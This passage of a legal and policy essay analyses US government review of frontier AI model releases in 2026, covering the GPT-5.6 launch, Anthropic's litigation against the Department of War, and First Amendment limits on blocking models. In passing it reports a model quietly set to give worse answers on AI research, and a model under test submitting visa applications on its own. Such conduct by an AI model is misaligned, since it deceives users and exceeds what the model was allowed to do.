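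A developer can ask the government whether the order covers a model. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to these partners, although many press reports described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warns that a developer and the government could restrict a model to the trusted partners indefinitely. The order doesn't rule this out, but a company that needs paying customers would have little reason to agree to it.

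Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any law. A developer that does take part gains no legal protection, because section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If officials kept a model for 50 days, the developer could not sue under the order.

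The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves any powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic ten days later did not violate the text of the order, though it contradicted the spirit.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through the finished version with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The administration did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British AI Security Institute because it depends on developers for early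 access.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House's science and technology office and its National Cyber Director's office asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

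On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which means only that officials were told who the partners were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports Altman's version and adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but not one this strict.

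OpenAI's own tests gave some reason for caution. Sol, the strongest of the three versions, roughly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing benchmark while using about a third as much output. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical" for hacking. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

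OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it in its announcement. The company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", which it said kept the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It said cooperating was the fastest way to a general release, and asked for "a repeatable process" for future models.

CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official also said the order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c). But Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during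 talks with U.S.* that OpenAI had also said it received a green light. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly. This one had been fairly quick but was harder to understand, partly because the framework did not exist yet. A developer could also reasonably have wondered whose approval it needed. The order gives the NSA the main decision and the Commerce Department only a consulting role, yet Commerce's testers examined GPT-5.6 and the Commerce Secretary wanted to be sure of everyone's approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had already described a dispute between the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director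 over the Treasury's part in AI policy.

### Releases after July

The administration soon took more control over early access. Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same for Daybreak, a similar programme. The order had described the choice of partners as a collaboration, but in mid-July two people told CNBC that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

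Later launches are harder to assess. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical for hacking, a level that GPT-5.6 did not reach. Such a launch might follow a full 30-day review, a private negotiation over safeguards, or no serious government review at all. If the framework were public, outsiders could at least check what was supposed to happen. Altman may have been right that reviews would become smoother, which would favour the voluntary approach, but a review that had become too lenient would look just as smooth from outside.

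### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences when everyone else gets access. The article argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single one does. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October essay on the secret framework, so the two pieces represent one person's view.

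Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, came to the same conclusion from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he writes that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". While OpenAI was still waiting, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the GPT-5.6 request was evidence that the Anthropic order had not been a one-off.

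The administration can point to the text of the order and to OpenAI's account as evidence that the review was voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It had also started working with officials before the export-control order, so fear can't explain all of its cooperation. A developer may welcome a government test because the test can find mistakes and makes it easier to share the blame if something goes wrong.

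If OpenAI had refused, a general release on 26 June would still have been legal, whereas a licensing law would have made it illegal. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline. OpenAI would have risked its main product in the hope that the department would hold back, or that a court would reject the department's legal theory before customers left. Few companies would take that risk, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July 2026 for a hosted model with this much hacking ability.

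The evidence that it is a lasting system is weaker, consisting mainly of one forced withdrawal, one launch delayed by 13 days and reports about who chose the partners. The arrangement also covers less than a licensing law would. It depends on a developer's fear of losing its foreign customers or the government's goodwill, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights can ignore it. American developers of hosted models have more to lose, and for them the arrangement has fewer legal limits than a licence would.

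### What is missing without a statute

Ball complains that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval, including, he suspects, the administration. He doesn't object to the government having a say over models this powerful. In *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares the situation with drug regulation. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has listed. It must explain the problem in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball thinks such procedures protect companies from politicians' impulses, though he does not want an FDA for AI.

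The GPT-5.6 review had no published standard. OpenAI's "many changes" may have made the model safer, but a rival could not learn from them what to fix before its own launch. Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. But this does not explain why the administration also keeps secret which models the framework covers.

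The 30-day limit is less useful than it appears because the order does not specify what happens when it expires. The Brennan Center asks what a developer should do if the tests are unfinished, or if it disagrees with officials about a repair. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but it has to guess how officials will react. A statute could either let the developer release the model after the deadline or require it to wait for a decision. Either rule would be clearer than the present one, though their effects on safety would be very different.

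Written reasons would also help the public tell a safety decision from a political one. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework, outsiders might not find out if it did.

An appeal is difficult when the government has only made a request. A developer that agrees to wait has no formal order to challenge in court, and if it argues that it was pressured, officials can reply that it agreed. Suing would also put it in a dispute with the officials who will review its next model.

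A statute would benefit others besides developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger. The order does not require developers to fix what the testers find. A law could give the testers authority and money. CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new testing process, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

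A statute would have drawbacks too. OpenAI waited less than two weeks between the limited and general releases, and a process with written findings and appeals could easily take longer. Just Security's essay also argues that a mandatory review would strengthen the largest developers, which have the resources to negotiate with Washington. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a policy paper on frontier AI, and an executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to override it. Several bills before Congress would replace the current arrangement with a statutory one.

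### Ball's alternative: auditing the company

Ball would rather take the technical judgments away from politicians. He borrows a distinction from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of regulation, between the democratic question of how much catastrophic risk a society should accept, which elected officials should answer, and the technical questions of how serious a particular jailbreak is and what it would let an attacker do. In June, senior officials had to answer the technical questions about Fable 5 with little time, limited expertise and an existing quarrel with Anthropic.

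Ball gives another example from the same launch to show where politics works well. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to give worse answers to some requests about AI research without telling users. People could tell this was unfair without a technical audit. They complained, and the company quickly backed down.

Under Hadfield's scheme, private bodies would compete to do the technical work, and public authorities would oversee them. Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued earlier that regulators should examine a developer's whole conduct instead of individual models. Together, the two ideas suggest independent auditors who check throughout the year how a company tests, secures and uses its models. These audits would cover internal deployment, which a review before release can easily miss, and a company with a good record would not have to negotiate every launch.

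Competition between auditors could weaken audits, however, because a developer choosing its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The public authority would need the expertise to recognise bad practices and the will to remove auditors who approved them. An audit of the company also does not settle what to do about a model that looks dangerous a week before launch. Someone would still need the power to block its release, unless the developer agreed to wait.

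### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In September the administration adopted a version of auditing without the public oversight that Ball wanted. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, speaking at the White House that day, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

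The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
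| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The audits themselves have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive the report in the autumn, after releasing several more models. The January standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with outside assessors by mid-November and may not need to change much. The accord could change more at companies that had no such agreements.

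The task force has sometimes sounded like a regulator. Its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

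But the accord has no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The Federal Trade Commission might act if a company falsely told customers that it had hired an auditor, but probably not if the company admitted it was late. The administration could criticise the company in public or make its next review unpleasant. An export-control order would be hard to justify, because a missing auditor does not show that a foreign intelligence service will misuse a model. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Unless it does, a company without an auditor on 1 January can keep releasing models.

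## Anthropic v. Department of War and the constitutional limits on blocking a release

No court has ruled on whether the federal government may block the release of an AI model. Anthropic did not challenge the June export order, and the customer that did, Legion LegalTech, dropped its case. But Anthropic had already sued in an earlier dispute over how the military could use Claude, and two courts have reached opposite results. That dispute was about procurement (what the government buys and from whom), not release, and Claude stayed on public sale throughout. The rulings are still relevant to blocking a release because the judges had to decide how much warning and explanation officials owe an AI developer when they act against it citing national security.

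### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

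That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. The fullest account of the talks is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

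On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even to write its advertisements.

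Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology bought by federal agencies |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgently at stake |
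| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Result so far | Cancelled on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction suspending the section 3252 designation, the President's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. They had not yet decided whether it was legal, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war against the harm to Anthropic,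 which they described as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

### Judge Lin's judgment of 27 August

Judge Lin's final ruling went further than her injunction, because by then the government had produced its records. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that any AI model carries the same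 risk. The only remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds, the first of which was retaliation. Under the First Amendment, officials may not punish a company for what it says on public matters. The company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government can then defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same anyway. The officials had described their own motives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum among the reasons for the higher risk rating. The government replied that Anthropic's refusal to sign was reason enough. Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions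 for years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

The judge also held that the government did not deserve the extra latitude that courts give it as an employer or a customer. She reasoned that a customer can stop buying, but only a sovereign can forbid other companies to deal with a former supplier, as the government had done. An agency that blocks a release is not a customer, so it would have even less claim to this latitude.

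The second ground was due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. Officials had publicly labelled Anthropic a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and Judge Lin held that they should first have given it notice and a chance to respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless officials can show a specific need for urgency, they must tell the company what they propose to do, disclose the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing. In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models.

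The third ground was the Administrative Procedure Act. Judge Lin found several violations:

- Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description.
- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted the conclusion and gave no explanation.
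- The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, the official on the other side of the negotiation.
- The reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

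Judge Lin cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors and the orders that nine agencies had issued, and she made the injunction permanent. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not identified a clear limit that he had broken. She did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, or whether the company had a property right in its federal business. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) notes that the order does not guarantee Anthropic a customer. The Pentagon may still buy its AI elsewhere.

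### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on the section 4713 designation, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing operation overseas. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would follow instructions. The majority rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. It rejected the speech claim because Anthropic had lost the business for refusing a contract term, not for arguing for AI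 regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Judge Lin also considered a government-wide ban and an order to boycott the company. Anthropic's refusal to sign may well explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why a company that supplies boots should have to stop using it too. The statutes also differ, because section 4713 does not require the risk to come from an adversary.

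The judges interpreted the facts they shared differently, though. Judge Lin treated the refused tasks as a minor problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She treated the overseas dispute as a question from one Anthropic executive that Amodei had since resolved. Her account is more detailed and, on sabotage, more convincing. The majority reasonably argues that a commander may not want a tool that sometimes refuses, but every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If refusals that a developer builds in openly count as manipulation of the product, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company it chose.

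Critics have focused on this breadth. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. The ruling also makes voluntary restraint more expensive. Anthropic lost the customer because it kept a restriction on a use for which it thought its model was unsafe.

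On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the San Francisco case, the government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold since April, and the August judgment has probably made that appeal moot. The government had 60 days to appeal the August judgment. For now, the section 4713 exclusion is in force but the section 3252 designation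 is not.

### What the rulings imply for a blocked release

If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one of 12 June, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and no written evidence, a court following Judge Lin would ask why the department could not have warned the company first. Commerce would have a better answer than the Pentagon did, because a working jailbreak of a model with millions of users might be an emergency, unlike a contract negotiation that has run for months. Even in an emergency, officials would still have to disclose their unclassified evidence and hear the company soon after sending the letter.

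The D.C. Circuit's ruling would give an agency more latitude, because the court accepted notice given after the agency has acted. But the government won there partly because it had given notice, supplied a rationale and allowed Anthropic to contest it. An agency that blocked a model and never explained why would have difficulty defending the decision under either ruling.

The developer would also need an interest that the Fifth Amendment protects. This should be fairly easy to show if the model is already on sale, since an order to withdraw it would stop lawful sales. A company applying for its first licence is in a weaker position, because it may have no right to release the model until the licence is granted. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think due process is a small obstacle to an approval law, but they advise legislators to state clearly what a developer is entitled to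 and when that entitlement begins.

Retaliation would usually be harder to prove than it was in March, when Anthropic could cite on-the-record insults from the President and the Secretary of War. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned only foreign military intelligence in his June letter, so a company that suspected retaliation would have to prove it from the timing or from the department's treatment of rivals. A company challenging an export order mostly cannot bring claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Act would apply to a new blocking statute unless Congress exempted that too.

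Even if such a statute provided fair procedure, a developer could argue that Congress may not require official permission to publish a model.

### Prior restraint and the Freedman safeguards

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it happens. American courts distrust it more than punishment afterward, because the public never gets to judge what the censor removed. The government bears a heavy burden to justify a prior restraint, and it almost always loses. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

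Licensing schemes can survive if they come with the right procedure. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, deliberately showed a film without submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set out what a film censor must do:

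1. The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short period fixed by law, and must prove to the court that the film is unprotected.
2. Until a court has ruled, any ban may last only for the shortest period that a sound decision requires.
3. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a judge.

Under these rules, delay counts against the censor. In one Maryland case, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took six, which the justices considered too slow. Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even though it was expedited.

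The Court has since relaxed the rules for schemes that do not judge content. In 2002 it held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without going to court each time it refused one, because the city was managing the use of the parks regardless of any event's message. Such a scheme still needs definite standards and a way to challenge refusals in court. Otherwise, an official could refuse a permit because of the event's message.

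Mark and Scher base their argument on this difference. They think an approval rule for models would count as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow with proper safeguards. A rule letting officials classify AI research as secret would, they say, be a classic prior restraint, and to defend it the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so the paper's optimism about approval rules is not impartial. Its concession about research is more credible because it goes against the policy Mark and Scher favour.

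Secrecy is hard to maintain even with a court order. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case some months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

### The encryption cases and published weights

These rules apply only if publishing a model is expression. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it.

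Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1996 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that source code is speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and barred courts from reviewing the officials' decisions. These are largely the faults that the Supreme Court had identified in *Freedman*.

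The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Mark and Scher write, incorrectly, that the government withdrew the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still cite the opinion's reasoning as persuasive, but no court has to follow it.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains a precedent, though only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that code also performs functions, and that a court must weigh the government's interest in regulating them. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules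 on encryption were valid, because the government had changed them.

A year later, the Second Circuit in New York applied much the same idea to a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did on a computer rather than what it communicated to a reader.

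Model weights are further from ordinary speech than any of these programs, because people can't read them as they read source code. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That is the more likely result, but researchers do share weights so that others can study how models work, and the test in *Junger* is whether people use the material to exchange ideas. A university laboratory that published a small model alongside a paper would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff than a company releasing a product.

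Even if weights are speech, a rule about what a model can do would probably face only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids is plainly important, but the government would find it harder to show that blocking a particular release would help. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as good, the developer will argue that the rule burdens its speech without preventing attacks. The government's case is stronger because published weights, unlike a film, cannot be withdrawn after release.

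### TikTok and hosted access

A hosted model raises a different issue because its developer publishes only the model's answers. The developer sells a service, and governments routinely regulate services. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to them. An agency that suspended a hosted model because the model was breaking into computers could make a similar argument.

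The developer would answer that its customers use the model mainly to read and write, so shutting it down would restrict an enormous amount of speech. The best guide to that argument is *TikTok v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2025. Congress had passed a law that would make the video app TikTok unavailable in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. TikTok and a group of its users said the law violated the First Amendment.

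The Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern that China could use the app to collect data on Americans was unrelated to what people said on it. The government also argued that China might secretly manipulate which videos people saw. The Court did not rely on that argument, which was closer to regulating speech, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone. It gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security and did not demand proof that China had already misused the data.

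This is encouraging for supporters of a blocking statute. If the justices would allow the closure of a platform that half the country used for speech, they might well allow an agency to delay the release of a model that can attack a power company. The agency could also rely on predictions of harm, which it would need to do because the purpose of blocking a release is to act before the harm occurs.

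But TikTok is a weaker precedent than it looks. Congress itself examined one company and wrote its decision into law. Under a licensing statute, officials would make a new decision for each model, which would leave far more room for favouritism. ByteDance could also have kept the app running by selling it, without changing any videos, while a blocked developer might have to change its model's outputs. And the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that they were being cautious about new technology.

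### Rules about what a model says

A blocking rule is most vulnerable when it depends on a model's output. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, but to deny that the model itself has speech rights. Readers also have a right to receive speech, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law interfered with that right.

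If an agency refused to approve a model because it criticised the president or gave answers that officials considered biased, the courts would almost certainly overturn the decision. A safety licence that became a political one, as Turner Loesel fears, would therefore be unconstitutional. This protection is incomplete because a company that needed approval within weeks might quietly adjust its model instead of suing, and the dispute would never reach a judge.

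It is less clear whether a rule could block a model for giving instructions for making a nerve agent or a working exploit, because that rule would depend on content. But the First Amendment does not protect speech that is part of a crime, and in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. The safest rule would restrict a tested ability, such as completing an attack on a simulated network, rather than forbid subjects. It would allow a model that explains how exploits work but might block one that can carry out the attack without help. Ability is harder to separate from subject matter in some tests, such as a biology test that consists entirely of questions and answers.

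Developers have also raised free-speech defences when people sue them over injuries. Those cases usually concern compensation for past harm, so rulings in them would not determine whether an official may block a model before its release.

### How much power an agency would have

Even a power that the Constitution allows must come from Congress. For forty years judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, particularly if it has been consistent for years.

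This would have weakened the Commerce Department's case if Legion's suit had continued, because a judge would have owed little deference to the department's new view that remote access to a model is an export.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle, because it requires Congress to have clearly granted any power of great economic and political importance that an agency claims. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on an old, general provision to push power stations away from coal. The Court could well block a licensing system for frontier AI on the same grounds if an agency built it by reinterpreting a law about exports or defence supplies. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval scheme needs new legislation.

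National security may be an exception. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine in that area, where Congress usually means to give the president wide discretion. He was writing only for himself, but his argument would help the government defend a narrow emergency order more than a permanent system for approving commercial products.

Congress can still give an agency discretion after *Loper Bright*. If a statute tells an agency to block models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties, Congress has deliberately left the agency to judge which risks are unreasonable, and courts will mainly check that the agency stayed within the statute's limits and reasoned sensibly. Congress must still supply a guiding principle, but the Supreme Court has accepted very general ones, so a statute that named the harms and the factors to consider should meet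 this requirement.

Mark and Scher worry most about speed. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them before the rule takes effect, which often takes more than a year. By then a threshold based on today's hacking tests would be useless. Congress could put the lasting parts, such as the harms and the deadlines, in the statute and let the agency update its tests by a faster procedure. Developers would then have less chance to object to a bad test, so they should at least be able to challenge it when the agency uses it against them.

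### A statute that could survive

Supporters of a blocking power can do much to protect it from legal challenge by drafting it narrowly. Congress should grant the power explicitly and say which models it covers, so that officials don't have to infer it from a law about something else. The grounds for blocking should be a short list of severe harms and the model abilities that could cause them. An express ban on considering the political or social views in a model's output would protect developers and help the government in court.

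The agency should have to decide within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. If it does nothing, the developer should be free to release the model. Some people worry that an understaffed agency will miss something in that time. A sensible compromise would let the agency ask a judge for a short extension when it can point to a specific danger in the test results. Judges have experience with such requests, and the developer would at least know how long it had to wait.

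Before blocking a model, officials should give the developer written reasons and the unclassified evidence, and consider its reply. In a real emergency, the statute could allow an immediate order that expires after a week or two unless the agency holds a hearing by then. The official who signs the order should not be negotiating a contract with the company. Hegseth's designation failed in court in San Francisco partly because the Pentagon ignored safeguards like these. Writing them into law is therefore useful only if a court can enforce them.

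The agency should also have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Instead of banning a hosted model, it might limit access to vetted users, require a better classifier or switch off one ability. It has fewer options when a developer plans to publish the weights, and a court would probably accept a longer delay in that case. The statute should not cover research papers or the algorithms they describe, because the developer's First Amendment case is strongest there and a ban would achieve least.

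Finally, the statute needs a fast route to a judge. Anthropic got its preliminary injunction in San Francisco 17 days after it sued, about as long as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under export controls. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case a week after hearing it. Courts can move about as fast as the industry, but usually only when a statute or an emergency makes them. Congress could send these cases directly to one appeals court, as it did with section 4713, and give that court a deadline of a few weeks.

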